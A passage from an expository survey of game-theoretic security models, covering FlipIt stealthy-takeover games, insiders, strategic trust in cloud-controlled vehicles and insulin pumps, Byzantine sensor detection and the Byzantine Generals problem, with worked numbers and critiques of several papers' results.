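Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, if neither player sees the other's moves, moving at regular intervals beats every other "renewal" strategy with the same average rate of moves. In a renewal strategy, a player draws each interval between moves independently from the same probability distribution.

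Random timing leaves some long gaps between resets, and a break-in is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Suppose the defender still resets 1.25 times a month on average, but is equally likely to do so at any moment, however long ago the last reset was, so that the intervals follow an exponential distribution. After a break-in, the average wait for the next reset is then 24 days instead of 12. If the attacker keeps to its old schedule, its share of time in control rises from 12.5 to about 25 percent.

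Regular timing works badly, however, if the attacker can find out when the last reset took place. An attacker with a stolen password, for instance, can keep trying it until it stops working. Once the attacker knows the schedule, it can break in immediately after every reset and control the system almost all the time. Laszka and colleagues think regular timing is probably the most common strategy in practice, since most systems require new passwords or keys at fixed intervals.

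The attacker doesn't need to know in advance that the defender moves at regular intervals. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) give one player a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards. The algorithm receives the time of the opponent's last move only when it makes a move itself. They prove that, against an opponent who moves at regular intervals, the algorithm converges on moving immediately after each of the opponent's moves.

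Exponential timing removes this advantage, because the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees the last reset can then do no better than to break in at regular intervals or give up. If the defender resets 1.25 times a month in this way, the attacker does best to break in about every 40 days, and controls the system 48 percent of the time. This is far better for the defender than losing the system almost completely, but far worse than losing it 12.5 percent of the time.

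The defender can also reset the system so often that attacking is no longer worthwhile. If the attacker can't see resets, evenly spaced resets at any rate above 1/(2k) are enough, because the average break-in is then too short to cover its cost, k. An attacker who can see resets may hold the system for the whole interval between them, so the threshold doubles to 1/k.

| Defender's timing | Resets per month | Does the attacker learn of the last reset? | Attacker's share | Defender's net gain |
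|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, in equilibrium | 1.25 | No | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| Regular and announced | Just above 1.25 | No | 0% | 0.87 |
| Regular | 1.25 | Yes | Nearly 100% | −0.13 |
| Exponential | 1.25 | Yes | 48% | 0.39 |
| Regular or exponential | Just above 2.5 | Yes | 0% | 0.75 |
| Fixed wait, then exponential | About 1.4 | Yes | 0% | 0.86 |

The second row is another case where commitment helps the defender. If the defender announces a reset rate slightly above the equilibrium rate, the attacker gives up and the defender gains more than it does in equilibrium. This is the defender's best policy if a break-in costs more than about 54 percent of what a reset costs. As with Bob's phone calls, once the attacks stop, the defender will be tempted to stop resetting.

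The last row comes from simulations by van Dijk and colleagues. After each reset, the defender waits for a fixed time, here about two weeks, then resets again at a random time. This avoids wasting resets soon after the last one, but the attacker still can't predict exactly when the next will come. It raised the defender's net gain by 15 to 140 percent over plain exponential timing, depending on the costs. They don't know whether another distribution would do better.

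A defender can drive the attacker out only if resets take few resources. If a reset takes as many resources as a break-in and the attacker can see when the last reset happened, a defender who resets at regular intervals can at best break even. Resetting at random, exponentially distributed intervals gives the defender a net gain of 0.13, but the attacker still controls the system about three quarters of the time.

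### Several systems

An attacker often needs more than one key or machine. Laszka and colleagues study one case in which the attacker must hold every resource to control the system and another in which any single resource is enough. An example is a system with three keys, where both sides use exponential timing and move equally often on each key.

If the attacker needs all three keys and steals them all at once, and the defender also changes them all at once, the attacker has control half of the time. If the defender instead changes the keys at separate times, this falls to 25 percent, because recovering any one key ends the attacker's control. If the attacker needs only one key and steals keys at separate times, the defender does better by changing all three together. The attacker then has control 75 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent if the defender changes them at separate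 times.

The last two figures show how badly a defender can do when any one of several keys will let an attacker in. The 50 and 25 percent figures are for an attacker who steals all three keys together. If the attacker stole them at separate times, and the defender also changed them at separate times, the attacker would have control only 12.5 percent of the time.

Laszka and colleagues also looked for an equilibrium with two resources by letting each side in turn switch to its best response. In the vast majority of cases the strategies never settled, which they take as a sign that no equilibrium exists. This method can cycle even when there is an equilibrium, so the result isn't proof. Still, it leaves a receiver with no obvious p to take from such a contest. Other versions, some of which *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) reviews, require the attacker to hold a certain number of resources or limit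 how often the players can move. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) gives both sides a budget.

### Insiders

An employee with access can leak part of a system's value while the defender still controls the system. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds such an insider to the contest between attacker and defender. The insider may be malicious and steal for personal gain, corrupt and paid by the attacker, or careless. The defender knows only the probability of each type, so the game is Bayesian.

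Suppose the insider is certainly corrupt and leaks 30 percent of whatever the defender controls. Control is then worth less to the defender, but the defender still resets the system 1.25 times a month because that rate depends on the attacker's costs. The attacker breaks in more often, and its share of time in control rises from 12.5 to 18 percent. The defender's net gain falls from 0.75 to 0.45.

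When there is a malicious insider, the defender can do better if its own resets cost more. Suppose the insider can take up to half of the value, but stealing is worthwhile only if the defender has control more than 80 percent of the time. If break-ins cost the outside attacker 0.4 and resets cost the defender 0.07, the defender has control 82.5 percent of the time, so the insider steals and the defender's net gain is 0.33. If resets cost 0.17, the defender has control 79 percent of the time, the insider doesn't steal, and the defender's net gain is 0.58. Jiao and colleagues explain this as deterrence, but it might be more accurate to say that the outside attacker has left too little for the insider to steal. This is not a good reason for a defender to raise its costs, since the effect depends on an insider who knows how control is divided and calculates precisely.

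Jiao and colleagues also find that the probability of a careless insider has no effect on the equilibrium. This follows from their setup, in which all types of insider leak the same amount, and the careless type doesn't influence that amount because its payoff is zero.

In *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, the attacker learns of each reset after a random delay and then breaks in at once, if it attacks at all. An insider can shorten the delay by tipping off the attacker or lengthen it by protecting the target. If the times between resets and the delays are exponentially distributed, with averages L and D, an attacker who always responds controls the system L/(L + D) of the time. With resets a month apart on average and an average delay of about a week, that is 80 percent. Doubling the delay reduces it to 67 percent.

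The paper's formula gives 60 percent for the first case, but it appears to be wrong. It subtracts the average delay from the average interval, but the attacker breaks in only during intervals longer than the delay, which are longer on average than the rest. When L and D are equal, the formula gives the attacker no control, although the attacker would learn of half of the resets in time to attack. The paper's equilibrium rates come from the same formula, so they need recalculating before anyone uses them.

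### Defenders that learn

In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) train defenders by reinforcement learning and add a third option, a check that reveals who has control without changing it. Each game lasts 100 steps. Each step of control adds 1 to a player's score, a check subtracts 1 and a takeover subtracts 2.

Defenders trained against a single type of attacker scored 40 on average against that type, but typically did badly against others. The best defender trained against a changing mixture of attackers scored 31, compared with 23 for one trained against each attacker in turn. Against variants absent from training, they scored about 32 and 14 respectively. All the attackers were simulated and followed simple rules, such as moving every four steps or in bursts, so the results don't show how a learned defence would do against a person trying to exploit it.

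The training goal also affected how often the attacker had control. One version counted a game as won if the defender had control at least half of the time, and another required 70 percent. The first version scored higher, 31 against 27, but left the attacker in control 24 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the second. Someone who relies on the system's messages would prefer the stricter version.

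### How reliable is the figure?

The 12.5 percent depends on the defender knowing what a break-in costs the attacker, and it is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the defender resets every 24 days because it believes a break-in costs 0.4, when the true cost is 0.36. Every break-in is now profitable, so the attacker speeds up until another would cost more than it gains, at a rate of

√(d/(2k)) ≈ 1.32 a month.

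The attacker then holds the system 53 percent of the time. Misjudging one cost by a tenth has more than quadrupled p. If the true cost is 0.2, the attacker holds the system 65 percent of the time, whereas a defender who knew the cost could have limited this to 25 percent.

Even if the defender has the cost exactly right, the attacker earns zero at any rate up to the defender's own, so it has no reason to prefer the rate that gives it a 12.5 percent share over one that gives it any other share from zero to 50 percent. A receiver should therefore be wary of using the equilibrium figure in a trust decision as if it were a measurement.

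The defender can add a margin of safety at a fairly low cost. Resetting twice a month instead of 1.25 times costs an extra 0.075 and makes attacking unprofitable for anyone who can't see the resets and whose cost per break-in is above 0.25. But a receiver often can't tell whether the defender has added this margin.

The basic model also assumes that every takeover gives the attacker full control immediately. Oakley and Oprea mention a version called FlipLeakage, in which the attacker gains control gradually. If a thief needs weeks to find anything useful, frequent resets protect more than the attacker's share of time in control suggests. The difference may be small for a receiver, because an attacker who can send one convincing message doesn't need the rest of the system.

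Resets can also fail. If one in four has no effect and neither side changes its schedule, the attacker's share in the example rises from 12.5 to about 21 percent. If half fail, it rises to about 35 percent. These figures optimistically assume that each failure is independent of the last. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a variant in which reinstalling software removes an attacker who used a previously unknown flaw, but patching does not. In that case, a defender who only patches would never remove the attacker, so a single break-in would give the attacker control permanently.

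## Should a device obey a service that may have been taken over?

In FlipIt, each side's effort depends on what control of the system is worth to it, and so far that value has been a given number. But an attacker who takes over a navigation service gains little if the cars that use it ignore its commands, and the company that runs the service then has little reason to defend it. The value of control therefore depends on whether users trust the service, which they should decide based on how often the attacker controls it.

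In *Flip the Cloud*, Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu model this loop as a game with three players. An attacker and a defender compete for control of the defender's cloud service under FlipIt's rules. Whoever controls the service sends commands to a device, such as a self-driving car, which can obey them or fall back on its own, more limited controls. The device can't see who is in control, so it has to rely on the compromise probability p, which here is the fraction of time the attacker controls the service.

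### The trust benefit

The trust benefit is how much better the device does on average by obeying a command than by ignoring it. Suppose a car gains 2 by obeying an honest service, which has traffic data that the car lacks, and loses 6 by obeying an attacker. If both would send the same kind of command, the command reveals nothing about who sent it, and the trust benefit is

2(1 − p) − 6p = 2 − 8p.

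The car should obey if p is below 0.25. This is the clerk's threshold rule again, except that p now comes from the contest.

Suppose a month of control is worth 1 to either side when the car obeys, a reset costs the defender 0.1, and a break-in costs the attacker 0.4. As in the earlier FlipIt example with these costs, the attacker has control 12.5 percent of the time. The trust benefit is 1, so the car should obey. Because it obeys, control is worth 1 to both sides, as assumed, and no player has a reason to change strategy.

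Suppose new malware cuts the cost of a break-in to 0.1. If the car keeps obeying, the attacker has control half the time and the trust benefit is −2, so the car should ignore the service. But control of a service the car ignores is worth nothing, so the attacker has no reason to keep breaking in. Once the attacks stop, the car should obey again, and the attacks resume.

In the conference slides *Game Theory for Cyber Deception*, Pawlick (2018) calls this the "Telemarketer Cycle", presumably after people who stop answering unknown numbers until the sales calls die down, then start answering again.

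### Solving both games at once

*Flip the Cloud* introduces the Gestalt equilibrium for games linked in this way. It consists of a compromise probability and the value of control to each side. The contest, played with those values, must produce that probability, and the device's best response to that probability must produce those values. The case with p at 12.5 percent is a Gestalt equilibrium.

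The contest and the commands go on at the same time, and players choose their strategies before knowing how the other game will turn out. The games therefore can't be solved by working backwards from the last stage, as game theorists usually do when a game has several stages.

In the basic contest, the attacker's share was c/(2k), with c the cost of a reset and k the cost of a break-in. If a month of control is worth v to the attacker and w to the defender, the share becomes

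p = cv/(2kw)

as long as this is no more than one half. Beyond that point the attacker is the faster side, and its share is 1 − kw/(2cv). In both cases p depends on the ratio of the two values and not on their size. If control becomes twice as valuable to both sides, both move twice as often and p stays the same.

### Why attackers send ordinary commands

The device can also consider what a command would make it do. The car in *Flip the Cloud* works out how it would steer on its own and treats a command as high-risk if it differs from its own choice by more than a set amount. With a limit of five degrees, a car that would steer two degrees left would class a command to steer four degrees left as low-risk and one to steer twenty degrees left as high-risk.

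An attacker can do more damage with a high-risk command. But if honest services never sent high-risk commands, sending one would reveal the attacker, and the device would ignore the command. The attacker therefore does better to send whatever an honest service would send, so the two types pool. In the paper's only separating equilibrium, the device ignores commands from both types.

Attackers and defenders that pool could both send high-risk commands or both send low-risk ones. Pawlick and colleagues, who extended the model to several services in iSTRICT, assume that an attacker prefers to have a high-risk command trusted and a defender a low-risk one, since normal operation rarely requires drastic commands. Suppose that both send high-risk commands and the device trusts them. The attacker already has its best possible outcome, so only a defender could gain by switching to low-risk commands.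 By the intuitive criterion, the device should therefore trust a sender who switches. Defenders will then switch, and attackers have to follow them.

The criterion doesn't rule out every unhelpful equilibrium. The device might ignore all messages, even though it would gain by trusting low-risk ones, because it would suspect anyone who started sending them. Both types of sender could gain from being trusted, so the criterion doesn't rule out this suspicion. Pawlick and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the senders choose an equilibrium they both prefer. This is a strong assumption to make about two opponents, although a defender might be able to establish the convention alone by sending only low-risk messages.

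Refusing high-risk commands limits the damage from each attack and can make attacks less frequent. Suppose that resets and break-ins cost the same, and that control of the service is worth 2.5 to the defender, who sends low-risk commands. To the attacker, control is worth 5 if the car obeys high-risk commands and 1 if it obeys only low-risk ones.

| The car obeys | Value of control to the attacker | Value of control to the defender | Attacker's share of the time |
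|---|---|---|---|
| All commands | 5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Only low-risk commands | 1 | 2.5 | 20% |

The filter lowers p because it takes value away from the attacker but not from the defender. Its weakness is that it treats a command as suspicious for differing from what the car would have done on its own. A service with information about an accident around the next bend is most useful when it sends such a command.

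In the one case that *Flip the Cloud* solves, honest services also prefer high-risk commands. While p is low, honest and compromised services both send them, and the device obeys. Once p passes a threshold, both switch to low-risk commands, which are worth obeying even when they come from an attacker. The device therefore never has to ignore the service completely, and the cycle described above doesn't arise.

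### Several services

A device in iSTRICT takes data from several cloud services, each with its own attacker and defender. It chooses whether to trust each service in a single decision, because the value of one source depends on what else is available. A ship with two position signals can ignore one of them more easily than a ship with only one.

The services send the device measurements instead of commands. The device keeps a running estimate of its position and speed, and uses it to predict each measurement. The difference between the measurement and the prediction is called the innovation. If a car expects its GPS signal to give a position of 4 and receives 5, the innovation is 1. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for combining noisy measurements, would then move the estimate part of the way towards 5.

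Kalman filters cope well with random noise but not with large false readings that an attacker inserts. iSTRICT therefore classes a measurement as high-risk if its innovation, the difference between the measured and predicted values, exceeds a threshold, and the device can leave such measurements out of its estimate. It can also leave out low-risk measurements from a service that is too likely to be compromised. The clerk had no comparable way to predict what a genuine email would contain. *How Physicality Enables Cy-Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2025) surveys the wider field of trust among networked physical systems.

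Pawlick and colleagues compute an equilibrium by alternating between the two games. Their algorithm finds the device's best decisions for the current probabilities, calculates the value of controlling each service, and solves the contests again. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, which takes four rounds in an example with four services.

| Service | Cost of a reset | Cost of a break-in | Most that the attacker's share could be |
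|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $2,000 | 5% |
| 2 | $100 | $800 | 6.3% |
| 3 | $50 | $10,000 | 0.25% |
| 4 | $30 | $12,000 | 0.13% |

The last column is c/(2k), an upper limit because these attackers value control less than the defenders do. The paper gives the attacker no time in control of the third and fourth services. FlipIt's formula gives a share slightly above zero, but the difference hardly matters at these costs. For the car facing cheap malware, the same algorithm would go around the cycle indefinitely.

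### Two vehicles with unreliable GPS

Pawlick and colleagues test the framework in a simulation of two self-driving vehicles that try to stay 8 units apart. The vehicles have an on-board camera and range finder, which are assumed to be safe from attack. They also have two compass readings that are hard to attack and two GPS signals that come through vulnerable cloud services. A control cost penalises the vehicles for straying from their targets and steering too much. The table gives averages over ten runs of each case.

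| What the attackers do | How the vehicles treat the GPS signals | Average control cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add large errors | Use all readings | 191,463 |
| Add large errors | Reject surprising readings | 42,531 |
| Add small errors | Use all unsurprising readings | 93,448 |
| Add small errors, with more frequent takeovers of one signal | Use all unsurprising readings | 923,300 |
| The same | Ignore that signal | 133,043 |
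| Add small errors after the same fall in attack costs | Trust that signal some of the time | 136,873 |

With large errors and no filter, the vehicles at one point come within about 4 units of each other. The filter cuts the cost by more than three quarters if the attackers don't adapt. If they adapt by keeping their errors small enough to pass the filter, they undo about a third of that reduction. The filter is still useful, but testing it only against attackers who ignore it would overstate its benefit.

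In the fourth row, a lower attack cost raises the probability that one GPS signal is compromised from 3 to 10 percent. FlipIt's formula implies that the cost fell by about 70 percent. The vehicles nearly collide, and they do better to ignore the signal.

Pawlick and colleagues report that ignoring the signal, or trusting it only sometimes, cuts the average cost by a factor of at least six. Most of that reduction comes from three of the ten runs, where the cost of using the signal exceeded a million and made up 84 percent of the total. In the median run, the cost falls from about 245,000 to about 135,000 if the vehicles ignore the signal, less than a factor of two. An engineer may well care most about the three worst runs, but ten runs are too few to show how often such runs happen.

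Trusting the signal some of the time did no better than ignoring it. This is expected, because a device has a reason to mix the two only when they are equally good.

### Is there a ceiling on the probability of compromise?

iSTRICT's most striking claim is that strategic trust guarantees a worst-case probability of compromise, whatever attacks and defences cost. The ceiling is the value of p at which the trust benefit of low-risk messages falls to zero, which is 25 percent for the car. If p were higher, the car would ignore the service and the attacker would have no reason to take it over. If p is exactly 25 percent, the car can obey some commands and ignore others, and Pawlick and colleagues argue that this partial trust holds the attacker at the ceiling.

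Every equilibrium of their model stays within the ceiling, but that is useful only if an equilibrium exists. *Flip the Cloud* left the question of existence for future work, and iSTRICT offers a proof.

The proof is easiest to follow on a graph with p on the horizontal axis and the ratio v/w on the vertical axis. The contest produces a continuous curve, on which p rises with the ratio. The device's decision produces a step. If p is below the ceiling, the device trusts low-risk messages, and the ratio is those messages' value to the attacker divided by their value to the defender. If p is above the ceiling, the device trusts nothing, both values are zero, and the paper sets the ratio to zero. At the ceiling, the proof joins the two levels with a vertical line representing degrees of partial trust. The curve must therefore cross the step somewhere, and the crossing is an equilibrium.

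With several services, Pawlick and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, best known for proving that Nash equilibria exist, to show that an equilibrium exists. The theorem requires that the ratios possible at each p form a set without gaps. They argue that this holds because partial trust gives each side an average of its payoffs with and without trust.

That is true of each payoff but not of their ratio. If the device trusts a share t of messages, control is worth tv to the attacker and tw to the defender. The ratio is

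tv/(tw) = v/w

for every t above zero. It falls to zero only when t is exactly zero. The vertical line in the proof therefore consists of just its two end points, and the contest's curve can pass between them.

The car facing cheap malware shows what this means in practice. Resets and break-ins both cost 0.1.

| Share of commands the car obeys | Resets per month | Break-ins per month | Attacker's share of the time | Trust benefit |
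|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 50% | −2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | −2 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | −2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2 |

Partial trust makes the attacker break in less often, as Pawlick and colleagues expect, but it also makes the defender reset the service less often, and the two effects cancel. The car should obey nothing in the first three rows and everything in the last. This game has no equilibrium, so the theorem as stated is false, and the ceiling cannot be used to predict what will happen. If the players go around the cycle instead, the car will sometimes obey a service that the attacker controls half of the time.

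Using the two payoffs instead of their ratio doesn't fix the proof. The payoffs shrink smoothly to zero as trust falls, but the attacker's share stays at 50 percent until the payoffs reach zero, then jumps to zero. Trusting high-risk and low-risk messages to different degrees wouldn't help either, because under iSTRICT's assumptions about payoffs, trusting high-risk messages can only raise the attacker's value relative to the defender's.

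The same problem affects the last row of the vehicle simulation. The paper says that partial trust will hold the compromise probability of the GPS signal between 0 and 10 percent, but under its formulas the probability is 10 percent for any amount of trust. The simulation shows how the vehicles drive under partial trust, but not that attackers and defenders would produce the probability that makes partial trust sensible. Pawlick labels this equilibrium "unstable" in his slides, which is more cautious than the paper's wording.

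Even the zero in the last row of the table depends on the defender having control when the contest starts. If the car stops listening to the service while the attacker has control, neither side has any reason to move, so the service could stay compromised indefinitely.

### When partial trust does work

Partial trust lowers p if it reduces the value of control by a larger proportion for the attacker than for the defender. Suppose the defender has other customers, so control is worth 0.5 to the defender even if the car obeys nothing, and 1 if the car obeys everything. The attacker cares only about the car. With all other figures as before, there is now an equilibrium in which the car obeys one command in three. Control is then worth 1/3 to the attacker and 2/3 to the defender. The defender resets the service every 18 days and the attacker breaks in every 36 days, so the attacker has control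 exactly 25 percent of the time, matching the ceiling.

In this equilibrium, however, the car gains nothing from the service. The ceiling is by definition the point at which obeying the service is no better than ignoring it, so a device that relies on the ceiling to contain the attacker does only as well as it would using only its own controls.

The result is worse in the opposite case, where the defender cares only about the car but the attacker has another use for the service, such as stealing customers' data. Suppose control is worth at least 0.5 to the attacker whatever the car does. Ignoring commands then reduces the value of control more for the defender than for the attacker. In the only equilibrium, the car ignores the service, the defender gives up, and the attacker always has control, so p is 100 percent, four times the supposed ceiling. iSTRICT excludes this case by assuming that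 nobody gains from messages the device rejects, but that seems a poor description of many real intrusions, whose main purpose is to steal data.

The defender can also break the cycle by committing to a reset rate, as in the basic FlipIt game. If the attacker can't see when resets happen, resetting the car's service slightly more than five times a month, or about once every six days, makes attacks on it unprofitable. The car can then obey every command, and the defender keeps about half of the value of control after paying for the resets. Without the commitment, if the car always obeyed, the defender would spend everything it gained from control on competing with the attacker.

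### Insulin pumps

In *Strategic Trust in Cloud-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with an Application to Glucose Control*, Pawlick and Zhu (2017) apply the idea to blood sugar control. Automated insulin delivery systems combine a glucose sensor, an algorithm that calculates doses, and a pump. In *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Niu and Lam (2025) warn that these systems' growing dependence on wireless links and automatic control creates security risks.

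A pump that takes dosing instructions from a remote service faces the same decision as the car, but trusting an attacker would do much more harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the pump gains 1 by following an honest service instead of its built-in settings and loses 99 by following an attacker. It should trust the service only if p is below 1 percent. If control is worth the same to both sides, a reset must then cost less than a fiftieth as much as a break-in. If refusing extreme doses reduces the possible loss to 9, the limit rises to 10 percent and a reset can cost up to a fifth as much as a break-in. Refusing extreme doses probably also makes the service less attractive to attack.

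Both calculations assume that the pump's fallback is safe, which may not be true if the fallback uses the same glucose sensor. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* describes a laboratory test in which researchers connected a commercial sensor to a simulated patient and used a smartphone app to overwrite the true readings stored on the sensor. A pump that distrusted its remote service but relied on a sensor altered in this way would still be acting on the attacker's data. The trust benefit compares obeying the service with ignoring it, so an attacker who can also corrupt the fallback changes both sides of the comparison.

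*GlucOS* (2024) describes a working system that doesn't require anyone to estimate p, which is a considerable advantage when nobody knows what a break-in costs. Its designers assume that the software choosing the doses may be malicious and that the pump's driver may have flaws. They prove mathematically that critical components behave correctly, and they give the user a part in the defence. From simulations and use by seven people, they report that the system keeps users safe and improves their glucose control even under attack.

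## How should several reports be combined when some sources are compromised?

A receiver with several sources can compare what they report. Suppose five sensors each report whether a pump is faulty, and the receiver believes the majority. Honest sensors are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A hostile sensor always reports the opposite of the truth.

| Hostile sensors | Honest sensors that must be right | How often the vote is right |
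|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 99.1% |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 94.8% |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 72.9% |
| 3 | Not possible | 0% |

When two of the five sensors are hostile, the vote is less accurate than a single honest sensor. But the receiver doesn't know which sensors are honest, and picking one at random would give the right answer only 54 percent of the time.

Engineers use the term "Byzantine sensor" for a source whose reports an attacker fully controls. They model the problem as a game in which the receiver chooses a rule for turning reports into a decision, and the attacker chooses what its sensors send. The attacker can take over only a limited number of sensors, since otherwise the receiver could not decide reliably. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) instead lets the attacker alter all of the data, but only by a limited amount.

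### Why half is the limit

Suppose four sensors monitor a pump, and an attacker can take over any two of them. If the pump is healthy, the attacker makes sensors 1 and 2 report as they would if it were faulty. If the pump is faulty, the attacker makes sensors 3 and 4 report as they would if it were healthy. The reports follow the same pattern in both cases, with sensors 1 and 2 indicating a fault and sensors 3 and 4 indicating none. No rule can therefore tell the two cases apart, however many readings the receiver collects.

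In *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Byzantine Sensors*, Ren, Yan and Mo (2017) use this argument to show that no rule is reliable against the worst attack if at least half of the sensors may be hostile. Their attacker chooses a fixed set of sensors, coordinates what they send, and knows the true state and the receiver's rule. The receiver knows how many sensors may be hostile but not which ones.

The same limit holds when the attacker is weaker. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) assume that hostile sensors act independently and know only their own readings. Suppose each sensor's reading is right 90 percent of the time. If half of the sensors are hostile and reverse every reading, a report is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. If 80 percent are hostile, they should sometimes tell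 the truth, as Trudy does when she is nearly always present. Reversing 62.5 percent of their readings keeps the reports useless.

The limit also applies to measurements such as temperature. *Towards a Unified Resilience Analysis* (2016) cites a result by Mo and Sinopoli that a receiver should discard all measurements if fewer than half of the sensors are secure. Noticing an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting for it. If two normally accurate thermometers read 20 and 35 degrees, one must be wrong, but the receiver needs a third to tell which. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) gives the general condition for recovering the true state when q sensors may be hostile. The sensors that remain after removing any 2q must still be enough to determine it.

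### How quickly repeated readings help

If the pump's state doesn't change, the receiver can wait for more readings. With three from each sensor, it can take the majority of each sensor's readings, then the majority of those five results. With two hostile sensors, this method is right 91.8 percent of the time, up from 72.9 percent with one reading each. With nine readings each, it is right 99.7 percent of the time.

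Ren and colleagues study how fast the probability of error falls as readings accumulate. After k rounds it is roughly proportional to e^(−ρk), so a larger ρ is better. For m sensors, of which n may be hostile, they prove that

ρ ≤ mC without an attack, and

ρ ≤ (m − 2n)C under the worst attack, if m is greater than 2n.

The Chernoff information, C, measures how well one honest sensor distinguishes the two states. For sensors that are right 90 percent of the time, C is −ln(2√(0.9 × 0.1)), or about 0.51. Each additional honest sensor then multiplies the error by about 0.6 per round.

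| Hostile sensors among five | Best possible ρ | Factor by which the error changes each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5C | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3C | 0.22 |
| 2 | C | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each hostile sensor effectively costs the receiver two sensors, because it also cancels out an honest one.

With two hostile sensors, the vote's error falls as fast as that of one sensor known to be honest. But ρ describes only how fast the error falls, and the vote's error starts higher, as the first table shows. The vote fails if any of the three honest sensors is wrong, so its error is about three times that of a single honest sensor, both after one reading (27 against 10 percent) and after nine (0.27 against 0.09 percent). About two extra rounds of readings make up the difference.

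Protecting against an attack can reduce accuracy when no attack occurs. Without an attack, voting by sensor achieves only 3C, because three wrong verdicts are enough to mislead the receiver, while pooling all the readings achieves 5C. But if two sensors always lie, the error under pooling falls by only about 6 percent a round instead of 40 percent. If sensors could send any number, one extreme reading might outweigh all the others.

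Ren and colleagues propose a detector that avoids this trade-off in some cases. If the readings from some group of m − n sensors closely fit one of the two answers, the detector accepts that answer. Otherwise it pools all the sensors' readings. When the sensors are equally reliable in both states, as in this example, it achieves the best possible rate both with and without an attack.

With other sensors, the receiver may have to choose between doing best without an attack and doing best under one. In the paper's example, up to two of nine sensors may be hostile, and an honest sensor reports a fault 60 percent of the time when there is one and 2 percent of the time when there isn't. The best possible ρ is 2.88 without an attack and 1.60 with one. The detector can achieve 2.88 without an attack and 1.43 with one, or 2.73 without and 1.60 with. A rival detector that discards the two highest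 and two lowest scores achieves 2.24 without an attack and 1.60 with one by the paper's formulas, although the paper's table lists 2.00 and 1.43.

These results describe what happens as the number of readings grows without limit. They assume that honest sensors' errors are independent and that the attacker never takes over more sensors. Kailkhura and colleagues warn that such results can fail with a limited number of sensors if the receiver doesn't know the attacker's strategy. The rates also give little information about the first few decisions, which may be all an attacker cares about.

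### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

The receiver can save time by deciding as soon as the evidence is clear, instead of fixing the number of readings in advance. *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (Li, Mo and Hao, 2019) studies a voting rule of this kind. A sensor votes for an answer once its readings favour that answer by a set margin. The receiver decides when all but c of the sensors have voted the same way, where c is the number that may be hostile.

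Suppose two of the five sensors are hostile and the margin is two readings. The receiver acts once three sensors agree. If the hostile sensors always lie, the receiver waits about 3.1 rounds on average and is wrong about 3.6 percent of the time. If it instead took exactly three readings from each sensor, it would be wrong 8.2 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues measure performance by the logarithm of one over the error probability, divided by the average number of rounds. They prove that their voting rule and the flipping attack described above form an equilibrium, in which this measure is

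(s − 2c)I

for s sensors. I is the average evidence from one honest reading, in whichever state that average is lower. In this example I is about 1.76, compared with 0.51 for C, so a test with a fixed number of readings needs more than three times as many to achieve the same very low error. Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, also find that a variable number of readings improves performance in the long run, even if the adversary sees all past observations.

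This is also a limit as the error probability approaches zero. In their simulation, Li and colleagues raise the evidence threshold to 100,000, which corresponds to error probabilities far lower than anyone needs. The small example suggests that stopping early also helps at ordinary error rates, but less than the formula implies.

### Agreement is not truth

So far there has been only one receiver. If several receivers have to act together, a hostile source can tell them different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

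If one of three generals may be a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant says that the commander's order was to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander gave them different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, and has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who received an order to retreat has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

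Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the two loyal ones each have at least two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants compare the same three orders and reach the same decision.

Lamport and colleagues show that coping with t traitors takes at least 3t + 1 generals if messages are unsigned. Coping with two traitors takes seven generals, and the algorithm may send up to 120 messages to deliver one order. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't reduce the number of generals needed.

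If traitors can't forge a loyal general's signature, the loyal generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors. A lieutenant can then prove what the commander ordered, and a commander who signs two different orders exposes his own deception. But a loyal general counts as a traitor if an attacker has secretly copied his key, as in FlipIt.

The requirement of more than three times as many participants as traitors applies to agreement, while the limit of one half applies to finding the truth from reports that reach a single receiver. A solution to the generals' problem guarantees only that all loyal receivers use the same input. Seven computers that take their data from one hijacked radar can agree on a false position. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend redundant radars as well as redundant computers in a missile defence system. The computers still need to agree on what each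 radar reported, or they might combine the reports differently.

### When the number of hostile sensors is unknown

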